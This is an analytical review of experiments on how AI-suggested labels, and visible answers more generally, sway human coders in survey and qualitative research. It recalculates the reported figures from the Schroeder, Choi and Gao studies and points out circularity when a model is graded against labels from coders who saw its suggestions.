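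In dependent verification, where checkers see the code already assigned, they repeatedly missed many errors. Statistics Sweden adopted a rule of thumb that half the errors survive this kind of check. Lyberg and Dean (1992), in *Automated Coding of Survey Responses*, report that the correction rate was often less than 50% and "sometimes considerably less". Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that checkers missed at least half of coding errors. People who checked lists of housing units did better, adding 81% of the missing units, presumably because a missing house is easier to notice than a questionable industry code.

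Lyberg also found that verifiers caught a fairly stable share of errors, so better coders reduce the final error rate more by coding than by verifying. Suppose one group of coders makes errors on 20% of forms, another makes errors on 10%, and any verifier catches half. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group verifies, 10% of the codes remain wrong. If they swap roles, 5% do. Lyberg recommended having the best coders do the initial coding, but managers resisted.

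The more accurate coders usually checked the work of the less accurate ones. These verifiers had little reason to think that the first coder knew better, yet they left many errors in place. So people can fail to correct an answer they see without having any special trust in its source, let alone in AI. Statistics Sweden later moved mostly to independent verification, in which coders do not see each other's codes.

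In the 2012 paper, Lyberg and colleagues looked to psychology for reasons. Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter later restated the framework as four principles in *Bias in the Loop*:

- People try to reduce mental effort, so they may accept an answer without checking it thoroughly.
- They rely on shortcuts, such as a first impression of how good the answers are.
- Liking a source, or feeling that it is similar or competent, can override reasoning.
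- People expect a system to be logical, so they assume that there is a reason for an answer even when it is a random error.

These partly overlap with the five explanations. The third is close to trust. The fourth could also lead a coder to invent a rationale for a mistaken label and apply it to later excerpts, which is a kind of false learning.

### An experiment with staged AI suggestions

Beck and colleagues tested the first three principles in a randomised experiment with 2,784 paid participants recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each participant checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The screen showed a figure for a particular year and type of emissions "according to the AI", and the participant marked it correct or incorrect.

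The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, which let them decide exactly where the errors would be. They copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Some figures had digits mixed up. Others were real figures from the table but for the wrong year or type of emissions. Some broke the rules shown on the screen, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company.

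The experiment varied three things at random:

- **Effort:** some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- **First impressions:** the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Payment:** some participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

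The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one. They counted missed errors and false alarms, where a participant rejected a correct figure.

As the effort explanation predicts, participants who had to type in a correct figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy was similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. The small difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for factors including age, attitudes to AI and time on the task.

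This is milder than the abstract of *Bias in the Loop* suggests. Both the earlier abstract and the one a journal published in April 2026 report the fall in corrections and the rise in accepted errors, but not the fall in false alarms. Besides adding work, the requirement to type the right figure may also have helped participants, because they had to find that figure first, and some would discover while looking that the AI's figure was correct. A coder who must name a better label before rejecting a suggestion could benefit in the same way.

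Neither of the other two manipulations made a clear difference. Participants who began with three wrong figures did about as well on the later tables as those who began with three correct ones. This is only weak evidence against trust as an explanation, because anyone who overlooked the early errors presumably had no reason to lose confidence. The bonus was also a weak incentive, worth an expected 7.5 pence to a participant with an average chance of winning.

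Attitudes to AI mattered more. The evidence comes from the 1,230 of 2,784 participants who had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than people with favourable attitudes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time on the task. However, the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful. The participants without survey answers performed much like those who were favourable to AI.

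Participants caught some types of error much more often than others. They caught mixed-up digits 82% of the time and figures from the wrong year or type of emissions about 77% of the time, but they caught errors that took an understanding of the rules to notice only 31% of the time. Each result comes from very few tables.

The 31% may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than deference to the AI on hard questions. In one table from the phone company BlackBerry, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly, so about four in five rejected a correct suggestion. They evidently did not defer to the AI when they lacked the knowledge to judge its figure. On difficult tables, many people didn't know the right answer and could either accept a wrong suggestion or reject a correct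 one.

The time data also suggest that participants weren't clicking mindlessly. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, and about as long on wrong figures as on correct ones. In the regression, participants who took longer overall caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Careful checking seems to have made them more willing to reject any figure, whether it was right or wrong.

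The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. Its participants also looked for numbers in tables, where a correct answer exists, whereas the town study's coder has to choose between *rushed development* and *distrust of institutions*, which may both be defensible. Participants did worst on the errors that depended on the rules, which are the closest parallel to coding because participants had to decide whether a figure met a definition, much as a coder applies a codebook.

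### Which explanations the evidence can separate

People tend to leave a visible answer alone even when it does not come from AI, so trust in AI is not necessary for them to accept a suggested label. Swedish verifiers missed errors by human clerks, and Langeborg and Eriksson's participants anchored as strongly on numbers they believed were random as on numbers from an expert. Trust in AI may still add to the effect, as the attitude results in *Bias in the Loop* suggest, but an experiment that changed only coders' trust would be better evidence.

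The effort explanation has experimental support, because participants randomly assigned to the extra typing made fewer corrections. But the effect on accuracy was so small that effort alone is unlikely to explain error rates like those in the Swedish census. The results also fit the idea that people accept whatever seems plausible. Mixed-up digits are plainly wrong to anyone who looks, while a figure that breaks a reporting rule looks fine. But the same pattern would appear if people didn't know the rules. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need coders who can identify the best label when they compare all the options but accept a merely adequate one when they see it alone.

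Anchoring and effort are hard to separate in ordinary coding software because a highlighted label is both the first one the coder sees and the easiest to keep. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted the suggested labels in advance, all five coders agreed on 38% of excerpts, compared with 8% without assistance.

Why people accept or reject a suggested label remains unclear even when they choose their own first. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants labelled material themselves, then saw an AI's labels and could revise their own. They changed about 16% of their labels on average, and about 52% of the final labels still differed from the AI's. Even if every change adopted the AI's label, participants switched in only about a quarter of the cases where they had disagreed with it. They may have anchored on their own label because it came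 first, or kept it because that took less work than changing it. Most participants also described their trust in the AI as moderate. The study had no comparison group that saw the suggestions first, so it can't show whether the order affected their choices.

Learning is the explanation with the least direct evidence. If a suggestion taught the coder in the town study to notice complaints about profit, the coder should keep noticing them after the suggestions stop, but none of these experiments removed the suggestions to test this. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data on AI advice, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This shows some discernment, because an anchor that worked regardless of content would influence people equally in both cases. But a correct answer is also more likely to seem acceptable, so people could show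 the same discernment without learning anything they would use on the next item.

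## How far do suggestions move coders when the categories are fixed?

When the codebook is fixed, suggestions can only change which of its labels coders apply. Schroeder and colleagues measured that change by having some coders label quotes from community conversations with GPT-4's suggestions and others label them unaided. A majority of the unaided coders agreed with GPT-4 on 40% of the labels it applied. Among coders who saw those labels as suggestions, the share was between 81% and 87%.

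### Two cities and seven groups of coders

The main material came from 28 small-group conversations that New York's health department and its partners organised in 2022. Residents talked about the help they had found during the pandemic and how they made their decisions about the vaccine. Community workers then wrote a codebook with 20 labels. A second set of conversations, held before Boston's 2021 mayoral election, had a codebook with 41 labels, such as *street violence* and *housing affordability*. The researchers drew 200 quotes from each set.

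Five people recruited through Prolific labelled each quote, and each person usually labelled 20 quotes under a single condition. They could tick any number of labels, including none. A label counted as the majority choice if at least three of the five ticked it.

Five groups coded the New York quotes. One worked unaided, and three saw GPT-4's suggestions, each in a different format: plain text, text marked as coming from AI, or highlighted labels. The fifth saw text suggestions from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. Two groups coded the Boston quotes, one unaided and one with text suggestions from GPT-4. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and neither model received labelled examples.

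The published version reports 350 coders, which matches the design of seven groups of 50 people, each labelling 20 quotes. The preprint, the source of the detailed figures here, reports 410. The larger number may include people who took part in a preliminary test or didn't finish their tasks. Both versions report that coders strongly adopted the suggestions and became more confident but no faster.

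### How many of the model's labels coders adopted

The researchers measured overlap as the share of a model's labels for a quote that the coders also applied, averaged over the New York quotes. They repeated the calculation with stricter votes:

| Coders who had to apply the label | GPT-4's labels, coders unaided | GPT-4's labels, coders saw them | Llama's labels, coders saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
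| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Uptake by majorities was therefore 41 to 47 percentage points. Without suggestions, majorities left out 60% of GPT-4's labels. If majorities with suggestions kept all the labels they would have chosen anyway, they also adopted 68% to 78% of the labels they would have left out.

A majority vote can exaggerate a change in individual behaviour. Suppose each of five coders, deciding independently, has a 45% chance of ticking a label unaided and a 70% chance when the model suggests it. A majority would then apply the label 41% of the time without suggestions and 84% of the time with them, a rise of 43 points when each coder's own rate rose by 25. Real quotes vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough guide, but the typical coder in the experiment probably moved less than the majority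 did.

How GPT-4's labels were displayed mattered less than whether coders saw them at all, since the majority overlaps for all three displays were within six points of one another. The displays differed most clearly in unanimous decisions, which were most common when the form highlighted the labels in advance.

Marking the suggestions as AI-generated made no notable difference to how helpful coders found them. This fits Langeborg and Eriksson's finding that the stated source of an anchor did not change its effect. But coders who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that a model had produced them, which would have made the two conditions nearly the same.

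Coders who saw suggestions took longer than those who didn't. In New York, unaided coders averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 78 seconds for those with text suggestions and 66 for those with highlighted labels. In Boston, the averages were 72 seconds unaided and 84 with text suggestions. Only the assisted coders had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions themselves slowed them down. Comparing the two displays is fairer because both groups answered that question. Coders with highlighted labels were about 12 seconds faster per quote than those with text suggestions.

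Assisted coders in New York also rated their confidence and their understanding of the task and the community higher. They did no better or worse on questions that tested whether they understood the task. Coders overall failed these questions 11.6% of the time. The questions were easy because the researchers had picked cases on which almost everyone in the preliminary test agreed. They could therefore identify coders who weren't paying attention, but probably not those who had stopped thinking hard about doubtful quotes.

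### A rare label that became common

The label *basing decisions on data* covers speakers who mention considering data, research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. The codebook's example is someone who saw studies linking the vaccine to heart problems and decided against it.

Majorities of unaided coders applied *basing decisions on data* to 4 of the 200 quotes, the fewest of the three labels for personal motivations. They applied *not wanting to get the virus* to 21 and *getting back to normal* to 16. With text suggestions from GPT-4, *basing decisions on data* rose to 19 quotes and tied for second place. A health department might spend little on publishing evidence about the vaccine if it read the first set of labels, but make it a priority if it read the second.

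If coders had simply moved towards labels they already used often, this label should have become rarer. GPT-4, however, suggested it often. The preprint's F1 scores show roughly how often, because F1 is twice the number of labels that two sources share, divided by the total number of labels they assigned. For this label, GPT-4 scored 0.36 against the 4 unaided cases and 0.81 against the 19 assisted ones. Both scores fit only if GPT-4 suggested the label for about 18 quotes:

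- It matched all 4 unaided cases: 2 × 4 / (4 + 18) = 0.36.
- It matched 15 of the 19 assisted cases: 2 × 15 / (19 + 18) = 0.81.

An appendix to the preprint gives GPT-4's count as 12, but a score of 0.81 would be impossible with that count, and 12 seems to be Llama's. With 18 suggestions, the assisted count was almost equal to the model's.

In the other four assisted cases, the AI did not suggest this label. Seeing it suggested for other quotes may have made coders more willing to use it, which would be a sign of learning. Or this group might have used the label more often even without suggestions.

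Similar arithmetic gives approximate counts of GPT-4's suggestions for other labels:

| Label | Quotes with the label, unaided majority | Quotes with the label, GPT-4 | GPT-4's F1 against unaided coders | GPT-4's F1 against assisted coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet community needs | 22 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Not wanting to get the virus | 21 | 51 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 15 | 17 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
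| Health education and support | 13 | 28 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Reducing barriers | 6 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Basing decisions on data | 4 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 overused some rare labels, but it also overused *not wanting to get the virus*, which was already fairly common. It suggested *unmet community needs* less than half as often as majorities of unaided coders applied it. Coders who followed GPT-4 would therefore have moved towards some common labels and away from others. A label's frequency does not predict well whether coders would use it more or less. GPT-4's suggestions do explain the one large change for which the preprint gives both counts.

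Coders did not always follow GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score of 0.55 for *unmet community needs* is possible only if assisted majorities applied that label to at least seven quotes where GPT-4 hadn't suggested it. The form let coders tick several labels, so they could accept a suggestion without giving up a label of their own. In a task that allows only one label per excerpt, they could add a rare label only by replacing another.

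The voting rule may account for part of the rise from 4 to 19. Suppose one of five coders ticks *basing decisions on data* on each of 50 quotes. That makes 50 ticks but no majorities. If suggestions led all five coders to tick the label on the same ten quotes instead, there would still be 50 ticks, but the majority count would rise from 0 to 10. Counts of individual ticks would show how much of the change came from coders using the label more and how much from coders using it on the same quotes.

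Some of the disagreement with GPT-4 may have come from the codebook. The name *reducing barriers* and the question on the coders' screen suggest a helpful community organisation. But the written definition covers any mention of a barrier or struggle in carrying out a health decision, and its example is a person whose doctor didn't listen. A coder who went by the name would rarely tick this label, while a model that applied the definition literally would suggest it often. In that case, GPT-4's labels would follow the codebook more closely than the coders' labels, even if they missed what the community workers had in mind.

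### How a model's suggestions can raise its own score

Researchers often use human labels to test whether a model is accurate enough to work alone. The test becomes circular if the coders have seen the model's suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect by grading the same model labels twice, once against the majority labels of unaided coders and once against those of coders who had seen the model's suggestions as text. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided coders and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

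Suppose that in the town study the model and unaided coders each put *distrust of institutions* on 20 excerpts, but only 10 excerpts get it from both, so the model's F1 score is 0.50. Coders who see the suggestions add the label to six more excerpts where the model suggested it and remove it from four where the model did not. They now use the label 22 times and match the model on 16 of its 20 suggestions. F1 rises to 2 × 16 / (22 + 20) = 0.76, and the team might conclude that the model no longer needs supervision.

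The lower score may not be the model's true accuracy either, because unaided coders can overlook labels that fit, and a correct suggestion then counts as an error. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring characteristics of speakers from short texts, a model sometimes found cases that human coders had missed. One was a remark that something didn't look vegetarian, which the model correctly labelled *vegetarian*. The rise from 0.47 to 0.79 shows that suggestions changed the reference labels a great deal, but not whether the labels got better or worse.

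Grading a second model on the assisted labels may not solve the problem. GPT-4's and Llama's labels had an average F1 score of 0.62 against each other, higher than either model's score against unaided coders. Llama would therefore probably also score higher against labels that GPT-4 had influenced.

A project on Polish texts shows how practical concerns can lead a team to use a circular test. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) used the DeepSeek-V3 model to label texts with 24 emotions and other qualities. Two people first checked 40 texts with the model's labels visible, and their agreement with each other and with the model was between 70% and 80%. When the researchers then hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for another 160 texts.

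Langner and colleagues reported agreement scores of 0.82 and 0.80 between the model and the two people, calculated in the same way as F1, and described this as strong alignment with human judgement. The small drop in the trial with hidden labels suggests that the model's influence on these scores was modest. But that trial involved only two people, who had already practised with the labels visible and could have learned how the model used them.

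The *WhoSaidIt* team avoided this problem by revealing the model's labels only after coders had made their own first judgements. They cited Schroeder and colleagues' experiment as a reason.

### Would experts have moved as far?

The New York and Boston coders were crowdworkers who were new to the codebook. In the preliminary test, agreement between coders was low to medium, depending on the label. People who are unsure which label fits have good reason to consider a suggestion. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists, or people with ties to the community, might reject more suggestions. However, policy experts who assigned topics from a fixed list have also shown signs of anchoring.

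Reference labels from specialists could also have shown whether the assisted coders had improved. The community workers who wrote the New York codebook had labelled quotes from the conversations, but the experiment took its reference labels from crowdworkers. *Bias in the Loop* took its reference values from a two-step expert process but, unlike the New York experiment, had no unaided group.

Even experts may disagree about the quotes where suggestions matter most. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared people's labels with those of several language models. On texts the models labeled differently, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60%. Disagreement between models may thus indicate that a text is ambiguous, and a single expert's answer would be a weak standard for judging coders on such a text.

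A newer model could influence coders more or less than GPT-4 did. If its labels matched those of unaided coders more closely, there would be fewer labels for its suggestions to change. But its mistakes might also be more plausible, so coders might accept a larger share of them.

### Newer experiments

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) found similar changes in how people labelled social media comments about the housing market. Participants first labelled, without AI suggestions, how worried the commenters were and what they blamed for high prices. The same participants then corrected labels that a language model had filled in. In the second round, they agreed with each other much more often, and both how often labels appeared and which labels occurred together changed significantly.

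The model's own labels did not show similar shifts between the rounds, which makes it less likely that the second round contained different kinds of comments. But the coders had gained practice by then, which could have changed how they used the labels even without suggestions. A second group that worked unaided in both rounds would have helped separate the effects of practice and the model.

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 people divide videos into segments and label each one as normal or abnormal, with and without suggestions from software built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With suggestions, average working time fell by 23% and people's labels became more consistent with each other, but there was no clear shift in the final labels. Agreement with a human consensus was about 0.64 in both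 conditions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce.

An earlier version, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (2025), reports that each person labelled five videos with suggestions and five without, and that half started with the suggestions. Varying the order controls for practice better than always putting the assisted round second. Each of the 30 videos went to six people, three of whom saw suggestions.

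The consensus in that version was based on all six people's votes. If suggestions pulled the three assisted people in the same direction, their votes would have pulled the consensus that way too, and the agreement scores could have understated the shift. Comparing each person with a consensus of only the unaided people would have been a stricter test.

The task also differed from the New York one in ways that could weaken the suggestions' influence. Participants had to watch the whole video before dividing it, and had to copy a suggested segment into their own workspace to use it. They also had only two categories, so much of their work was deciding where one segment ended and the next began. The researchers concluded that the suggestions mainly standardised those boundaries.

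A model might influence coders even without naming a label. In *ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026), four people labeled 500 remarks from conversations as positive, negative or neutral, and as opinions or not. They then read a language model's reasoning about each remark, with the model's label hidden, and could revise their answers. Average kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions.

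Those gains are hard to reconcile with the fact that coders revised only 0.74% of their sentiment labels. If two coders each revise 0.74% of their labels, their raw agreement can rise by at most about 1.5 percentage points. For that rise to add 0.22 to kappa, chance agreement would have to be around 93%, which would mean that nearly all the remarks had the same label. Kappa would then depend on the few remarks with other labels. The experiment also had no group that reviewed its labels without seeing the model's reasoning, so some of the revisions may have come from rereading alone.

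## Do coders settle for broader categories when a model drafts the list?

When coders have no codebook yet, a model's draft can change which labels exist. In the most direct test, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) had policy experts write a codebook with or without a draft from GPT-4. The unaided pair ended with 27 labels and the aided pair with 12. More than half of that gap arose when each pair merged its lists, which weakens it as evidence that the draft led coders to broader categories. The study better supports the narrower claim that people who start from a model's list add few labels of their own.

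### Four experts and a draft from GPT-4

The study used eight interviews, each about an hour long, with prominent people who shape India's AI policy. The first stage covered four of these interviews and involved four experts working in pairs. One pair worked without AI help. The other pair received a list of 22 labels with definitions, written by a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and transcripts in which GPT-4 had already labelled the paragraphs. Each expert read two interviews, so each pair covered all four. The experts first worked alone, then agreed on a list with their partner, and then all four discussed the lists and settled on one codebook.

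| | Labels from one expert | Labels from the other | Labels they shared | Pair's combined list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided pair | 14 | 21 | 8 | 27 |
| Aided pair | 14 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The aided experts mostly grouped or deleted GPT-4's labels and wrote few new ones. Choi and colleagues describe GPT-4's labels as general, with definitions that sometimes overlapped, and the unaided experts' labels as closely tailored to the interviews.

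The experts talked aloud as they worked, and two assistants took notes. The aided pair at first questioned how general GPT-4's labels were. Over time they grew more comfortable with the labels and found that these matched much of their own thinking, though they still complained that GPT-4 was too sensitive to particular words and produced overly broad labels. The pair may have become anchored to the labels, or they may have found them good enough for the job.

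The four experts grew more comfortable, but their reported trust did not increase overall. Before the study, one expected to trust a model's recommendations slightly, two were neutral and one expected to trust them to some extent. Their answers afterwards had the same distribution. Even so, all four preferred to work with recommendations, both before and after the study.

The unaided pair also struggled to decide how specific their labels should be. One expert worked sentence by sentence and applied specific labels, while another read the whole interview before labelling anything. People with such different habits would probably produce lists of different lengths even without help.

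### Where the gap between 27 and 12 came from

The unaided pair's combined list has 27 labels, which is the total from keeping every label and counting shared ones once (14 + 21 − 8). The same method would have given the aided pair 20 labels (14 + 12 − 6), but they cut their list to 12. If both pairs had kept every label, the gap between them would have been 7 labels rather than 15.

The draft may have encouraged the aided pair to cut more, since general labels with overlapping definitions are easy to combine. Or these two people may have preferred a short list. One pair in each condition is too few to tell. The way people work together can also affect the results. In *Effects of Collaboration on the Performance of Interactive Theme Discovery Systems*, Chen (2024) found that it changed the consistency, cohesiveness and correctness of the results from three coding tools.

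The experts' individual lists, made before any merging, differ much less. One aided expert and one unaided expert each had 14 labels. The other aided expert had 12 and the other unaided expert had 21, so a single prolific coder could account for most of the remaining difference.

GPT-4 proposed 22 labels, and the aided pair of experts grouped some of them into broader ones. Anchoring on GPT-4's list also doesn't explain why the pair's list was so short, because experts who accepted the model's labels as given would have ended with about 22.

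The teams also knew which of them had help from GPT-4. The unaided experts may therefore have tried harder to find things a model would miss, and the aided experts may have understood their job as editing. Another flaw would tend to make the two pairs' lists more alike instead. The study's script gave the experts two example labels, *Startup Ecosystem Development* and *Data Governance and Privacy*, before dividing them into teams. Both appear in GPT-4's list with the same definitions, so even the unaided pair had seen a little of the model's output.

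The researchers had also asked GPT-4 for broad labels. They wrote in the prompt that labels "must be as generalizable as possible" and broad enough to hold subtopics later, and they told the model not to add a second level. Earlier results on prompts suggest that a team that asked for specific labels might well have received a different draft.

Even a fair comparison of list lengths would not measure breadth. Suppose one codebook in the town study contains *side effects*, *clinic hours* and *religious objections*, and another contains only the first two. The second is shorter because it omits a topic, but none of its labels is broader. Broadening would mean replacing *clinic hours* with something like *access problems*.

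A shorter list may even be better. The codebook that all four experts finally agreed on had 20 labels, seven fewer than the unaided pair's. Choi and colleagues compared it with GPT-4's 22:

- Eight labels matched exactly.
- Five combined two or more of GPT-4's labels.
- Two came from splitting a broader GPT-4 label.
- Five had no counterpart in GPT-4's list.

When GPT-4's list and the final codebook covered the same topic at different levels of detail, the experts chose the broader version more often than the narrower one. GPT-4's list had *Education Enhancement and Innovation* and *Education and Literacy*, while the final codebook has only *Education*. But GPT-4's *Cybersecurity and Data Protection* corresponds to two separate labels in the final codebook.

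The aided pair helped write the final codebook, so it cannot serve as an unaided benchmark. Its definitions of *Digital Governance* and *Marginalized Populations* match GPT-4's word for word. The researchers describe the unaided pair's 27 labels as narrower, but readers cannot check this because the paper prints the final codebook and GPT-4's list without the two pairs' own lists.

### The five labels GPT-4 missed

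The five labels with no counterpart in GPT-4's list were ones that the unaided pair considered important. Choi and colleagues measured how often the experts applied them, first in the four interviews behind the codebook and then in the four interviews of the second stage:

| Label | First four interviews | Second four interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society advocacy | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Policing and surveillance | 6.0% | 7.3% |
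| Policy institutions | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Academia | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Transportation | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The assistants noted that the experts "adamantly" defended *policing and surveillance* during the final discussion, even though it covered a fairly small part of the interviews. It's easy to see why a policy analyst would, because a government's use of AI to watch its citizens is worth a label even if interviewees seldom mention it. The experts also objected to GPT-4's label *Gender Studies*, the name of an academic field, and replaced it with *Gender Issues*.

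The figures only partly support Choi and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 missed important concepts that were rare. If the figures are shares of all the labels assigned, the average label in a 20-label codebook has a 5% share, and the five missing labels averaged 6.7% in the first interviews and 4.7% in the second. If they are shares of paragraphs, which usually received one to three labels, the missing labels were probably somewhat less common than average. Either way, *civil society advocacy* was not rare in the interviews that GPT-4 used for its list.

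The missing labels *academia* and *transportation* are about as broad as *agriculture*, which GPT-4 did include in a slightly longer form. So the gaps in its list do not show a consistent preference for either common or broad labels.

Gaps in the model's draft matter most when every coder starts from it. Both pairs had the same interviews, and the unaided pair brought these five labels to the final discussion from their own reading. If all four experts had started from GPT-4's list and added as little to it as the aided pair did, some of the five labels would probably be missing from the codebook.

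### The same experts with a fixed codebook

In the second stage, the experts applied the agreed codebook to the four remaining interviews, which averaged 44 paragraphs. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and checked GPT-4's labels on another, so each interview had one aided coder and one unaided coder.

Average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.439 for unaided experts and 0.715 for aided ones. Unaided experts applied 44% of GPT-4's labels and aided experts applied 71%, so uptake was about 27 percentage points. GPT-4's F1 score, calculated from its average precision and recall, would rise from about 0.50 to 0.75 if it were scored against the aided experts' labels instead of the unaided experts' labels. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar rise among crowdworkers, which suggests that expertise gives only limited protection against the influence of AI suggestions.

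The averages conceal large differences between the four people:

| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, unaided | Kappa with GPT-4, aided | Words per minute, unaided | Words per minute, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |

Expert 3 worked almost four times as fast with suggestions, but agreed with GPT-4 hardly any more than before. Expert 4's agreement with GPT-4 increased the most, and that expert worked more slowly. Each expert coded two different interviews, so some of these changes may come from differences between the interviews.

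Choi and colleagues report that suggestions raised average speed from 96 to 225 words per minute, an increase of 133%. That calculation excludes Expert 4, whose work was disturbed by interruptions. With Expert 4 included, the average rises from 135 to 221, an increase of 64%. The researchers kept Expert 4 in the agreement figures. Without that expert, suggestions raise kappa from 0.49 to 0.67, which is a smaller increase than with Expert 4 included but still considerable.

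The paper's statistical test makes the result look more certain than it is. It treats 176 paragraphs as independent, and on that assumption chance would produce such a difference about once in 90 trillion tries. But paragraphs labelled by the same person are not independent, since someone who tends to defer to GPT-4 will do so on many of them. In a test on the four experts' individual changes, chance alone would produce an average change at least this large about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09). The much larger experiment with crowdworkers is better evidence that suggestions move people towards the model's labels.

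This stage provides no evidence on whether coders settle for broader categories, because all 20 labels were on one level and the researchers do not report which labels experts used more or less often when they saw suggestions.

### Suggestions based on a partner's labels

A larger experiment measured the variety of labels, though its suggestions did not come from a language model. For *CoAIcoder*, Gao, Choo and colleagues (2023) recruited 64 people with no experience of qualitative analysis, trained them briefly and put them in pairs. Each pair labelled two mock job interviews, discussed the labels, wrote a codebook and applied it to a third interview.

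The researchers randomly assigned eight pairs of coders to each of four conditions. In the first, coders worked without suggestions. In the second, a small classifier offered up to five labels based on the coder's own earlier labels. In the other two, the classifier learned from both partners, who worked one after the other in one condition and at the same time in the other. Coders saw suggestions only when they asked for them, and did not know that some came from their partner.

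| | No suggestions | From own labels | From both partners, in turn | From both partners, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for first coding | 19.0 | 18.1 | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| Kappa in first coding | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Different labels per pair, before discussion | 14.9 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Different labels per pair, after discussion | 6.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Kappa when applying the codebook | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

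Suggestions drawn from both partners' labels roughly doubled agreement in the first coding and reduced the number of different labels by about a third. Suggestions based only on a coder's own labels had neither effect. The drop in variety therefore probably came from exposure to the partner's labels rather than from receiving suggestions.

A pair of coders can have fewer different labels because they share more of them, even if neither coder uses fewer or broader labels. Suppose two coders each create nine labels. If they share three, the pair has 15 different labels. If they share eight, it has ten, a third fewer, although each coder still has nine labels that are as specific as before.

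Discussion reduced variety far more than the suggestions did. Pairs without suggestions went from 14.9 labels to 6.0 when they wrote their codebook. By then the differences between the four groups were small enough to be due to chance, and the pairs without suggestions had the shortest codebooks on average. This strengthens the objection to reading much into Choi and colleagues' counts of 27 and 12, which were taken after two people had combined their lists.

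Total time was 57 minutes without suggestions and 47 when partners worked at the same time with a shared classifier, but the overall difference could be due to chance. For the first coding alone, pairs who worked in turn with a shared classifier were reliably faster than unaided pairs. The 20-minute limit may have hidden some of the benefit, because unaided pairs came close to it.

Gao and colleagues may also have removed the clearest cases of broadening. They replaced four pairs that failed their quality checks, and one warning sign was a coder using a single broad label, such as *experience*, for everything. They don't report which conditions these pairs came from. The instructions also encouraged participants to create a wide range of labels, which a real project might not do.

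One participant's remark points to a way that suggestions could lead coders to broader labels even if the model never proposes one. This coder preferred *introduction to leadership* to *introduction to event planning* because the first could apply to many interviews, while few candidates would have organised an event. Gao and colleagues speculate that coders might write broader labels if they notice that the system handles them better, but they did not test this. Coders also feel some of this pressure without AI. A researcher interviewed for *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2025) described how hard it is to find a label for one passage that also applies to others.

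### What people do with a language model's draft

*CollabCoder* (2024) tested a system that used GPT-3.5 to suggest labels, propose compromises between two coders and group the labels they agreed on. Sixteen people, most of them beginners or new to qualitative analysis, worked in pairs on 15 book reviews with this system and another 15 with Atlas.ti Web, a commercial program in which they coded the reviews and grouped the labels by hand.

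Participants used suggestions, either directly or as a starting point, for 77% of their labels on average, but individuals varied widely. Both members of one pair took all their labels from GPT-3.5, then let it make all their final decisions to finish quickly. In another pair, the members wrote 93% and 80% of their labels themselves.

A model's draft does not always lead to a shorter list. At least six of the eight pairs ended with more groups in CollabCoder, where they could start from GPT-3.5's draft, than in Atlas.ti, where they grouped labels by hand. One pair had eight groups with the draft and two without it. The extra groups may have come from longer discussion rather than from the draft, since pairs discussed their labels for about 24 minutes in CollabCoder and 11 minutes in Atlas.ti. One pair ran out of time and skipped the Atlas.ti discussion altogether.

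One beginner even found GPT-3.5's suggestions too detailed and preferred to summarise them under broader labels. Another participant noticed that coders who would have grouped the reviews by sentiment might group them by content because GPT-3.5 had done so. This would change what the categories describe without necessarily making them broader.

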